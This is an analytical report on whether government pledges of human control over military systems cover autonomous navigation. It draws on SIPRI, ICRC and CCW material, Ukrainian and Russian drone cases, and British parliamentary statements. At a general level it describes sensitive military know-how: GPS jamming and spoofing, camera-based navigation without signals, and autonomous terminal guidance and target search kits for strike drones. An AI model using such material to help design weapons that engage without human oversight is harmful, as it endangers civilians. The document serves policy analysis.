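# Autonomous navigation and other non-weapon functions in military systems: whether human-control commitments cover them

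## What military machines do on their own, and what governments promise about them

An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship that operates with nobody aboard. Several navies use small armed ones as patrol boats. Suppose one patrols a busy strait overnight. An operator ashore marks the area on a screen, and the boat's computer plans a route through it. The boat alters course for ferries and fishing boats without waiting for an order. It monitors its engine for faults and sends its radar picture to other ships and to shore. If the radio link fails, it goes home. It also carries a machine gun, which fires only when an operator, looking through the boat's cameras, gives the order.

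Many governments have made human-control pledges, which are public statements that weapons, or the use of force, will stay under human control. The patrol boat seems consistent with such a pledge because a person fires the gun. But no one steers the boat for most of the night, and it is much less clear whether the pledge applies to steering.

Singapore already has boats close to this one. The defence ministry's fact sheet, *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* (MINDEF), says they began operational patrols in January 2025. Each is 16.9 metres long, carries a 12.7 mm gun and needs two remote operators, compared with a base crew of 23 on the navy's crewed littoral mission vessels. More than 1,000 vessels a day pass through the waters they patrol. The ministry reports over 1,000 hours of autonomous operation at sea without a human having to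 step in. When sea trials began, Defence Pioneer (2021) reported that one operator plans the patrol path, which the boat then follows by itself, and the other controls the weapons.

Other navies are moving the same way. In March 2026 the Royal Navy chose a supplier for 20 uncrewed surface vessels, at a price of £12.3 million including tax, according to Naval Today's *UK moves forward with Project Beehive, plans 20 new uncrewed surface vessels* (2026). The US Navy's first deployment of a crewless surface vessel alongside a carrier strike group began in October 2026. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* discusses the problem of what such a vessel should do once the ship controlling it is gone.

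### Five kinds of task

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer for diplomats from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the autonomous functions of military systems into five areas. The right-hand column below applies them to the patrol boat.

| Area | Typical tasks | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigation, take-off and landing, collision avoidance, return to base | Planning the route, keeping clear of ferries, going home when the link fails |
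| Health management | Fault detection, self-repair, power management | Engine checks |
| Interoperability | Working with other machines, including in swarms, or with people through speech and gesture | Sharing data with other vessels |
| Battlefield intelligence | Collecting and analysing data of military value | Picking out unusual traffic, if the navy installs software for it |
| Use of force | Detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting targets; fire control | Nothing without the operator |

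Boulanin described mobility, health management and interoperability as "operational functions". Delegates and experts increasingly saw the real legal and ethical problems in battlefield intelligence and the use of force, which some of them called the "critical functions". The distinction is still used, but most people now take "critical functions" to mean only selecting and attacking targets. Under that definition, everything else a military system does on its own, from steering to sharing data, is a non-weapon function.

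*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the full study, appeared a year later under the same title. It kept the five areas but renamed the use of force "targeting". Its dataset covered 381 systems from twelve countries, 175 of them armed. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion to some degree. At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of these, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to engage, while 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not determine which description fitted another 31.

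The count is from April 2017, was never complete, and left out guided missiles and other munitions. But the proportions are so uneven that even considerable error would not change the overall finding that, at the time, it was normal for a crewless military vehicle to steer itself and unusual for one to fire without an operator.

### Remote-controlled, automated, autonomous

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. A background paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) defines three terms as the literature on military robots tends to use them.

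A remote-controlled system follows the directions of a distant operator. When the Royal Navy (2026) announced its purchase, it mentioned a recent exercise in Scotland in which remotely controlled vessels watched and escorted a ship. An automated system runs without an operator but only follows rules that its programmers fixed in advance. An autonomous system also runs without an operator, but it can set its own course of action and adapt to its surroundings within the limits of its software.

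Automated and autonomous systems are hard to tell apart in practice. Singapore's ministry calls its boats' navigation autonomous, yet it describes the collision-avoidance software as a rules-based system, which sounds more like automation on the definitions above. At a second expert meeting, recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), all three speakers in the session on definitions agreed that no clear line separated automated weapons from autonomous ones. One saw no technical difference, since both can operate without a human once someone has switched them on. For human control, whether a person is directing the function while it runs matters more than which label applies.

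A bigger difficulty is that none of the three words fits a whole machine. The patrol boat's gun is remote-controlled and its steering is not, so there is no single answer to whether the boat is autonomous. Boulanin called it "imprecise, if not meaningless" to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a system, and preferred to ask about each function separately. The ICRC similarly noted in its background paper that people describe armed drones as remote-controlled, although many of their functions, such as take-off, landing and navigation, are automated.

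An example from the same paper is the Protector, an uncrewed surface vessel that several countries already used in 2014 and that could carry a small gun and grenade launcher. According to the manufacturer, the weapon could either be operated by remote control or select and attack targets automatically while a human supervised. Switching from the first mode to the second turns a remotely operated weapon into one that most definitions would count as autonomous, without changing the hull or how the boat navigates a harbour.

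### How the debate narrowed to selecting and attacking

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. At the early meetings, states had trouble agreeing on what they were discussing. Boulanin found that some defined autonomy broadly enough to include weapons already in service, while others defined it so narrowly that no existing weapon would qualify.

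In March 2014, the ICRC brought officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts to Geneva. For that meeting, it defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can independently select and attack targets, with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. Two months later, in a statement published as *Autonomous weapons* (2014), it told CCW delegates that this definition excluded weapons whose critical functions a human operator controls remotely. Under this definition, the patrol boat is not an autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself.

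The background paper justified this choice on the grounds that handing over the selection and attack of targets raises doubts about whether anyone can use the weapon in accordance with IHL, and whether it is morally acceptable for a machine to identify people and use force against them. Navigation does not raise those doubts in the same way. The choice was also practical, because most armed drones by then had highly automated take-off, landing and navigation, and some also responded automatically to a lost link. A debate about autonomy in general would have covered much of what air forces were flying because of functions that few people objected to. Boulanin's primer also gives navigation as its example of a function that can be autonomous without significant ethical, legal or strategic risk.

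By the 2016 meeting, the ICRC had spelled out its definition, in which "selecting" a target covered searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and "attacking" covered using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC also stopped considering how sophisticated the machine was. A crude weapon that selects its own target raises the same questions as a sophisticated one about whether it can comply with the law, whether anyone can be held accountable when it does not, and whether its use is ethically acceptable.

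The ICRC has held this position since. In *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, its statement to the second meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that took over the CCW talks, the ICRC said that autonomy in movement or navigation would not be "relevant to the discussions". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) repeats that autonomy in navigation does not by itself make something an autonomous weapon. The definition agreed in September 2026 similarly refers to identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

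Some participants in 2016 thought "selecting and attacking" too broad, because it covered existing weapons that states regard as lawful, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles. Others worried about what it left out. One speaker described a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom to choose its route. Such a robot could drive through a village and harm civilians without firing a shot, so the speaker concluded that programmers would have to limit its choice of route as well. Boulanin warned that better mobility and coordination could increase a weapon's offensive potential, and that the same technical advances could later improve autonomous targeting. Boulanin and Verbruggen later recommended that the CCW talks extend beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing.

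These objections do not show that the definition is wrong. A robot that runs someone over on its way to a target is dangerous in roughly the way a badly driven lorry is, and calling it an autonomous weapon would not make people nearby safer. But the objections do show that leaving navigation out of the definition implies little about whether autonomous navigation is harmless or lawful. The ICRC's 2025 paper excludes systems that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation, and that exclusion only sets the scope of its legal analysis.

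Steering can also be more closely tied to target selection than the patrol boat suggests. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a demonstration with a 14-metre craft that the arms company BAE Systems had fitted with its own control system. In one run, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it. In another, a human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement, and the system then controlled the gun and fired from about a kilometre away. A person made the decision to shoot, but identifying and tracking are on the ICRC's list of what selecting a target involves, and in the first run the boat identified the vessel and steered after it.

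### Pledges, policies, declarations and law

When officials speak of their country's "commitment" to human control, they may mean any of several things, which differ in who they are addressed to and what happens if someone ignores them.

Governments address pledges to the public and to other governments, and internal policies to their own staff. The British pledge, as the ICRC recorded it in 2014, was that "operation of weapon systems will always be under human control". The US Department of Defense's internal policy, a directive first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The directive binds officers and procurement officials, but the department can rewrite it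 without asking anyone abroad. Pledges and internal policies overlap, and the ICRC listed the British and American texts together as the only national policies then public.

Governments also make joint statements. Seventy states joined one on LAWS at the United Nations General Assembly in October 2022, and the Caribbean Community issued a declaration on autonomous weapons in September 2023. Such declarations are not legally binding, but they have more political weight than a minister's speech because a government that departs from one has to explain itself to the others that joined.

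A legal duty, by contrast, holds whether or not the government has promised anything about human control. IHL requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. The ICRC insists in its 2025 paper that human commanders and combatants must carry out such duties, because it is their task to determine whether an attack is lawful and they remain accountable for it. The operator of the patrol boat's gun therefore has to judge whether the target is lawful.

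Statements of the softer kinds depend heavily on their wording, which often leaves unclear which functions they cover. Boulanin and Verbruggen use "weapon system" for everything an engagement requires, including the platform (the vehicle, vessel or aircraft that carries the weapon), sensors, fire control and communication links. Under that definition, a promise that weapon systems will always operate under human control would cover the patrol boat's rudder. The same promise would cover only the gun under the ICRC's approach, which considers the critical functions alone. It is also unclear whether a government that promises human control over armed force has promised anything about the rest of the machine.

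## How machine navigation works and where it meets the weapon

It matters whether a commitment about armed force also covers steering, because steering affects the use of force. The path a machine takes affects whom it can hurt and whether anyone can still call it back, even on a patrol boat where steering and the weapon look separate. On some weapons, a single program both navigates and finds the target.

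### The navigation loop

A boat's navigation software works in a loop. It estimates where the boat is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. It uses radar, cameras and charts to work out what lies nearby. It plans a path that avoids those obstacles and leads to the next point on the route, then sets the rudder and throttle. By then the boat and other vessels have moved, so the software starts again with a new estimate. The operator who marks out the patrol area sets the goal and the limits, but nobody approves the thousands of small corrections that follow.

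Everything else in the loop depends on the position estimate. Machines usually combine several sources to produce it, because each source fails in a different way.

Satellite positioning systems such as GPS calculate a receiver's position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Under an open sky, the position is accurate to within a few metres, and the error does not grow during the journey. But the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. A spoofer can broadcast false signals, and the receiver may then give a wrong position with no sign of an error.

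Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. From a known starting point, the computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, and adds up the speeds to get position. This needs no outside signal, so jamming cannot disrupt it. But every small error carries over into all later estimates. The accumulated error, called drift, grows until something outside the vehicle corrects it.

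Camera-based map matching can supply that correction. According to a Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the drone's cameras scan roads, rivers and terrain, and software locates the drone by matching them to satellite images stored on board. The method needs good visibility and distinctive ground. Open water has almost no features to match, so a boat could use it only near a coast.

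Armed forces and their suppliers are working hard on the last two methods. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. One of the manufacturers, Skydio, makes a reconnaissance drone that tracks how features shift between camera frames and combines this with inertial measurements. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras found too few features from higher up, but the company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Another, Shield AI, sells software that combines data from cameras, GPS and inertial sensors into one running estimate of position.

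### Why forces want to do without the radio link

A remotely piloted drone depends on radio signals for both its position and its pilot's commands. In Ukraine, both signals often fail. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable object out to about 200 or 300 metres, the range at which an attacking drone makes its final approach. More powerful equipment covers larger areas, including a strip about 60 km wide along the border. Ukrainian jamming also disrupts Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the signal, and the pilot's video may arrive two or three seconds late.

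One way to defeat jamming is to control the drone through a cable. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, reports that drones trailing an optical fibre appeared in 2024 and made much of the existing jamming equipment useless against them. The other way is to put the navigation on board, so that the drone needs no outside signal. The two have opposite effects on human control, because the cable keeps the pilot connected until impact, while onboard navigation makes it practical to send a weapon where no pilot can contact it.

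Long-range drones depend on onboard navigation because they cannot trail a control cable for a thousand kilometres. CSIS reports that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners choose to avoid air defences. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but an operator mainly handled the final approach. By contrast, a person flies a small attack drone with terminal guidance to the target area, and the drone then completes the attack by steering itself over the last stretch. Both kinds have "autonomous navigation", so the term alone does not show whether a person or the machine controls the final approach.

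### What comes within reach

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) describes path planning, among other functions, as generally noncontroversial. That seems right for a single turn to avoid a ferry, but over a whole mission the route determines which people and objects come within range of the weapon.

Limits on movement can greatly reduce the area an armed boat can reach. For example, a boat that travels at 50 km/h for two hours can reach any point within 100 km, which in open water is a circle of about 31,400 square km. If it has to return within the two hours, the radius falls to 50 km and the area to about 7,850 square km. If the operator instead confines it to a square of 10 by 10 km, it can reach only 100 square km, roughly a three-hundredth of the full circle. A gun with a range of 1 km also covers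 a strip around the square, which brings the total to about 143 square km.

The larger area mainly means that the patrol boat's operator will see more vessels and have more chances to make a mistake. The consequences are more serious for a weapon that selects its own targets. The ICRC argues that its users must ensure in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. A commander might manage that for 100 square km of well-charted sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for 31,400 square km. This helps explain why the United Nations drafts include limits on area and duration.

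Those limits depend on how accurately the boat can estimate its position. Suppose it loses its satellite signal and its position estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance it travels. After 80 km, which the boat can cover by going back and forth inside the square, the estimate may be wrong by 800 metres. A boat that appears on the screen to be just inside the boundary could be well outside it, possibly in another country's waters. To be sure the boat stays inside, the operator would have to move each side of the square in by 800 metres, leaving 8.4 by 8.4 km, or about 71 square km.

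The same error can move the point of impact. If a weapon flies to a set of coordinates and its position estimate is 800 metres out, it will hit something 800 metres from where it should. The accuracy of any weapon sent to a place rather than an object therefore depends largely on its navigation. The patrol boat's gun is largely unaffected, because the operator aims at what the camera shows and does not need the boat's exact position. Map matching or a returning satellite signal would remove the drift.

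### Searching and finding

A loitering munition is a weapon that can fly over an area for some time before it attacks. If it picks its own targets, there is no point where navigation ends and targeting begins, because its flight path is also its search pattern. Its sensors scan the ground as it flies, and when something matches a stored description, the munition turns towards it.

In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one type of offensive weapon that could find and engage targets autonomously, the loitering weapon. Humans set three mission parameters before launch: how long the weapon would loiter, over what area, and what category of target it could attack. The first two limit the weapon's movement. If a government's promise to control such a weapon excluded navigation entirely, it would leave out two of the three parameters that humans set.

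Ukrainian companies have also been combining navigation with target recognition. CSIS describes a kit from the firm ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, that adds a camera, a small computer and recognition software to almost any strike drone. With an open-source autopilot, an operator can load a mission to find and destroy targets inside a chosen zone, and the drone can then carry it out without communication. The autopilot is ordinary civilian software for following waypoints, but here it guides the drone's search for a target.

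The effect of such searching is visible on Ukrainian battlefields. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, warned in July that moving depots farther from the front may not protect an army from medium-range drones, because the drones can loiter along lightly guarded roads and attack the convoys. Endurance and good navigation let drones look for targets in more places.

### After the link fails

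The patrol boat's lost-link rule sends it home when it loses contact. A different rule could make it stop, continue its patrol or, if it had different weapons, complete an attack. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance whether a human will have a later chance to stop the mission.

Ukrainian drones show how much the possible rules vary. One widely used guidance system, the VGI-9, has what CSIS calls a cruise control mode. When jamming disturbs the connection, the pilot switches this mode on, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. The pilot can then take over again and look for a target. This is autonomous navigation in a narrow sense, and losing the link only interrupts human control.

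If the link is lost after the pilot has locked the same system on to a target, the drone instead continues its descent without further input. If the connection holds, the pilot can still make small adjustments, for example to hit a tank's thinner armour. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, likewise reports that the software can steer a drone to a precise hit after the operator has lost contact. Buyers want this capability because an attack that ended whenever the link failed would be easy to jam.

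Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes Russian Molniya drones with cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Nobody could have recalled these drones after launch.

It is sensible for an armed boat to return home when it loses its link to the operator, but the operator then has no control over its movements just when something may have gone wrong, and the boat must still get through traffic without hitting anyone. Its gun cannot fire without an order, so it cannot fire while the link is down. If the designers changed one line of the lost-link rule so that the boat pursued its last contact instead of going home, the boat would be considerably more dangerous, even though the gun would be no more autonomous than before.

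### One camera for two purposes

To avoid a fishing boat, a patrol boat has to detect it and estimate its course, and it helps to know what kind of vessel it is. A weapon would need much the same information to attack the fishing boat, but its software would use that information to steer towards the boat instead of away from it.

That makes it easy to convert one function into the other. CSIS traces the target detection on Skydio's drones to software the company developed in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes and other moving subjects. Later versions recognise military equipment in ordinary and infrared images. Conn and colleagues note that a robot's path planning may include a learned function for recognising obstacles, and that a sophisticated navigation system could make a drone with facial recognition more effective against terrorists or a dictator's own citizens. They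 also warn that an error in one component can cause errors in others. If camera software misclassifies a fishing boat as a patrol craft, both the course and the information shown to the gun's operator may be wrong.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 combined most of these connections. Meduza reported that Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage of several Molniya drones. Ukrainian officials said one of these computers held both terrain images that could keep the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, where it selected its own target during the last part of the flight. It had reportedly been trained to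 recognise propane tanks. It did not get round a building near the station, exploded short of the tanks and killed three people.

The account comes from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the debris, and the New York Times did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. If the account is right, the recognition software may have worked as its makers intended, but the drone failed to navigate around a building. Somebody still chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, so the deaths were not a navigation accident. But anyone who investigated only how the drone selected its target would miss why it exploded where it did.

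### The last stretch

Terminal guidance is the hardest function to classify as weapon or non-weapon. In a demonstration that CSIS saw at The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flew a small drone by video and spotted a moving truck. At the flip of a switch, a red square appeared around the truck and the software took control. One algorithm tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved. The module costs between $50 and $100.

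People who make and study these systems do not agree on what to call guidance in the final approach to a target. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces use "last-mile navigation" to mean guidance that begins once the drone is within sight of the target and the operator has confirmed it. But the same study describes the VGI-9 as passing control to "autonomous engagement" at lock-on. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who lists terminal guidance and assisted navigation as separate kinds of "task-level autonomy".

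A government that promises human control over selecting and engaging targets can still buy any number of these drones if the last stretch counts as navigation, but buying them may break the promise if that stretch counts as engagement. The ICRC leans towards the navigation view in one respect, because it holds that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. That position does not settle cases where the software also finds the target.

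### How well it works in Ukraine

The most commonly cited figure comes from a CSIS study, which Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March. According to the study, autonomous navigation raised the share of drone attacks that engaged their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers.

These estimates come from people who used or sold the equipment, and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Front-line operators in the same study put the success rate of most small drones at 10 to 15 per cent, but that of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with a skilled pilot, the software perhaps doubles the odds of success. "Success" may also be defined fairly loosely, because operators expected the drone to hit a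 tank or trench somewhere within a "reasonable impact radius", not at its weakest point.

The study also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This roughly follows from the success rates, so it is not really separate evidence. If one attack in eight works, a unit needs about eight drones per target on average.

Other reports are mixed. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a Russian Telegram channel's claim that the Hornet, a longer-range loitering munition from an American company, has a success rate above 80 per cent. The channel, which analyses Ukrainian drones, has no obvious reason to flatter the Hornet, though it may have an interest in raising alarm, and it is unclear how anyone under attack could count the misses. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI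 targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS's study is more favourable, describing the VGI-9 as able to hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h.

The growth in numbers is easier to establish than the hit rate. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began to buy 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Axe dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on small drones and 2026 on medium-range ones. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source says that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Forces do not usually buy a product on that scale if it fails most of the time, so the sceptical pilot may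 have used an earlier version.

How often a person still chose the target is less certain. In February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues concluded that AI in this war mostly helped with terminal guidance, route correction and tracking, while human operators kept control over lethal decisions. Later reports make that harder to accept as a general description. Rozouvan describes the Hornet's optical system as being for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, though that description leaves open whether an operator approves the target before engagement. The Bumblebee, from the same maker, can pick out a target, lock on and complete the attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about drone autonomy.

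Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, first published in June 2026, that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. After being switched to a special mode, the drones allegedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. CSIS, whose interviews covered the same period, had found that humans still made the decisions to engage. Both accounts could be true if the test was an exception that few people knew about.

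### Did the human stay in control?

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a truck one kilometre away, which CSIS gives as the average range for target recognition in combat. At an illustrative 90 km/h (25 metres per second), the drone needs 40 seconds to reach the truck. Jamming cuts the video after 10 seconds, and the remaining 30 seconds of flight can be described in two ways.

On one reading, the pilot exercised control and the software only carried out the decision. The pilot looked at a particular truck, judged that it was a target and committed the weapon to it. Soldiers have long fired missiles that steer themselves to a chosen vehicle, and few people say that a machine decided to attack. The pilot may also be able to abort the attack for as long as the link lasts. WhoWhatWhy describes a test by The Fourth Law near Kyiv in which the operator locked on to an old Lada, the drone dived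 at it on its own, and the operator took over and aborted the attack just before impact.

The other reading is that control lapsed when the picture disappeared. The pilot approved an attack on one truck as it appeared at one moment. From then on, only the software's continued recognition connects that approval to whatever the drone hits. If the truck passes behind trees and two similar trucks come out, the software may pick the wrong one without the pilot knowing. The crew might also get out and surrender, or an ambulance might stop alongside, and a pilot who could still see would have a reason to call off the attack.

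The second reading cannot be right merely because the human is blind at the end, since a homing missile carries some of the same risks. It becomes much stronger when the software can replace a lost target with another that fits the same description, because the machine is then selecting the target, even if a person selected a different one half a minute earlier. A drone that flies on harmlessly or destroys itself when it loses the original truck stays closer to what the pilot decided. The word "navigation" in a sales brochure does not distinguish the two designs, so a government that wanted its promise to have a clear meaning would have to ask its supplier what the drone does after it loses its lock.

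The first reading also depends on how narrowly the human defined the target. In Zaporizhzhia an operator sent the drone to a petrol station, where it was meant to find a propane tank by itself. Someone defending the attack as human-controlled could call the station the target and the tank the aiming point. But by the same argument, a road could be the target and every lorry on it an aiming point, and almost any autonomous weapon would then count as human-controlled.

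The patrol boat avoids this problem because its gun fires bullets, which cannot switch targets in flight. The operator also orders each shot after any steering that affects it. If the navy replaced the gun with a launcher for small guided drones, it could keep the same navigation software and operator and still say that a person orders every shot. But the drones' guidance after launch would determine whether a person had chosen everything they hit.

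## What national pledges place under human control

A government that promises human control may mean control over force, weapons, the choice of target or a whole system. Only some of these promises cover the patrol boat's steering. How much a pledge demands also depends on what the government accepts as control, whether a person must exercise it during the mission or can do so beforehand, and whether the pledge mentions navigation. The United Kingdom illustrates these differences well because its ministers have repeated their pledge since 2013 and changed its wording several times.

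### The British promise of 2013

The best-known version comes from a House of Lords exchange on 26 March 2013, recorded in Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013). Lord Astor, a defence minister, said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons. He said a few naval defences could run in automatic mode, but naval personnel would always set the parameters. Lord Harris then raised Mantis, an experimental aircraft that the ministry had helped fund and BAE Systems advertised as "Able to fly by itself, able to think for itself". He asked whether the government saw a great difference between a drone operated from thousands of miles away and one that fires without human involvement.

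Astor agreed with him. He said automation was likely to increase in some military systems, as in cars, but his ministry had no intention of developing systems "that operate without human intervention". The ministry was also no longer involved in Mantis. Lord West, a former head of the navy, asked whether this meant giving up automatic defences against missiles and torpedoes. Astor compared automatic systems to a car's automatic gearbox, which reacts to a few signals in the same way each time. He ended by pledging that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control".

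Taken literally, and with the broad definition of a weapon system that Boulanin and Verbruggen use, this covers the patrol boat's steering. But Harris and West were asking about machines that fire by themselves. Harris had also asked about an aircraft whose selling point was that it flew itself, and Astor raised no objection to that. No British minister seems to have come closer to saying that autonomous navigation is compatible with the pledge. The comparison with cars suggests that Astor thought of self-steering as ordinary automation, but he did not say so. (Türkiye has made a statement on navigation in the United Nations talks.)

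Three months later Nia Griffith, an opposition MP, asked the Foreign Office what the government meant by human control and how much of it was enough. Hansard (2013) records that the minister, Alistair Burt, repeated Astor's words and then said in his own that "the operation of our weapons" would always be under human control. He answered Griffith that the armed forces would always positively identify targets as legitimate military objectives, with an appropriate level of command authority over selecting and attacking them. His answer covered only targets, not how the vehicle carrying the weapon moves.

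Another MP, Paul Flynn, asked about a naval weapon that works by itself once someone has set it up. Burt had discussed this with officials and understood that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". After that, a ship's defences could fire at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a button each time. This standard is fairly easy to meet. If it allows a weapon to fire automatically within set parameters, it should also allow a boat to steer itself within a patrol area that someone has marked. Using the patrol boat would therefore be consistent with the 2013 promise even if the promise did cover steering.

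Astor described stricter control in a written answer to West in November 2014, which the campaign group Article 36 discusses in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. He wrote that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. In a very small number of cases no human had acquired the target, but someone still had to authorise the release. Astor was describing practice and made no promise about the future. His account is also hard to reconcile with a missile defence that fires automatically, unless switching on the automatic mode counts as authorising everything it then fires.

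### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

In 2017 the Ministry of Defence published a doctrine on unmanned aircraft. According to an article in The Verge Today, the ministry repeated in the doctrine that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and said that its weapons would always be under control "as an absolute guarantee of human oversight". Mark Lancaster, then the armed forces minister, said it was right that real people operate British weapons.

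In 2017 the ministry promised not to build "fully autonomous" systems, but it defined the term so strictly that the promise covered only machines nobody knew how to build. Two academics discussed the definition in evidence to a later Lords inquiry. Watts pointed out in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the doctrine, which the ministry has since withdrawn, reserved the term for machines able to understand higher-level intent. Enemark observed in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that so strict a definition seemed to cover only systems run by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. A loitering munition that searched for lorries by itself would not have qualified, because it matches images and does not understand intent.

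The UK government repeated this assurance to the United Nations in 2024 but changed its definition of fully autonomous weapons to those that "operate without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. The definition now depends on what people do instead of how intelligent the machine is, which was the test in 2017. Under the 2024 definition, the lorry-hunting munition could count as fully autonomous if nobody had set suitable limits for it.

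The patrol boat's navigation is not fully autonomous under either the 2017 or the 2024 definition. It is far too simple to meet the 2017 definition. The 2024 definition concerns weapons, and this boat's weapons fire only when an operator gives the order.

### From "control" to "involvement"

By 2021 ministers had begun to speak of "context-appropriate human involvement". In a Lords debate that November, Lancaster, by then a peer, asked whether there would be human intervention in the chain from targeting to operating autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* quotes the reply of Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, that British forces "do not use lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". This commitment concerns lethal force, so it does not cover a boat that is only navigating autonomously.

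The phrase became formal policy in June 2022 with the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry did not rule out AI in weapon systems, but it required context-appropriate human involvement "in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". A person could meet this requirement by supervising in real time or by setting the system's operating parameters beforehand.

"Involvement" is weaker than "control", because people can be involved in something they cannot stop. The requirement also covers fewer machines than Astor's "weapons systems". The patrol boat's gun does not identify, select or attack anything until a person tells it to, so the 2022 sentence arguably does not cover even the gun, let alone the rudder.

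A 2023 Commons exchange, reported by Forces News, shows that the wording was deliberate. An MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that people should always have "direct human control" of weapon systems and that none should ever run autonomously. Instead of agreeing, Cartlidge repeated the 2022 sentence about weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and added that the country had no fully autonomous weapon systems.

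In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the new policy's recognition that there was a line machines should not cross, but complained that the policy lacked detail. Their complaint was fair, because a rule that requires whatever human involvement suits the context lets the ministry decide how much is needed.

### The Lords inquiry and the rules for all defence AI

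A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, set up in January 2023, published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The UK Parliament's summary, *Aspiration vs reality*, includes two recommendations that bear on navigation. One was to ensure meaningful human control at all stages, including the deployment of a system. The other was to adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapon systems, because autonomy can be present "in certain critical functions and not others". To define "partially" autonomous, the government would have had to list the functions that counted, which would have made clear whether steering was one of them.

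In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, published in February 2024, the UK government declined to adopt a working definition and pointed to its existing policies. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

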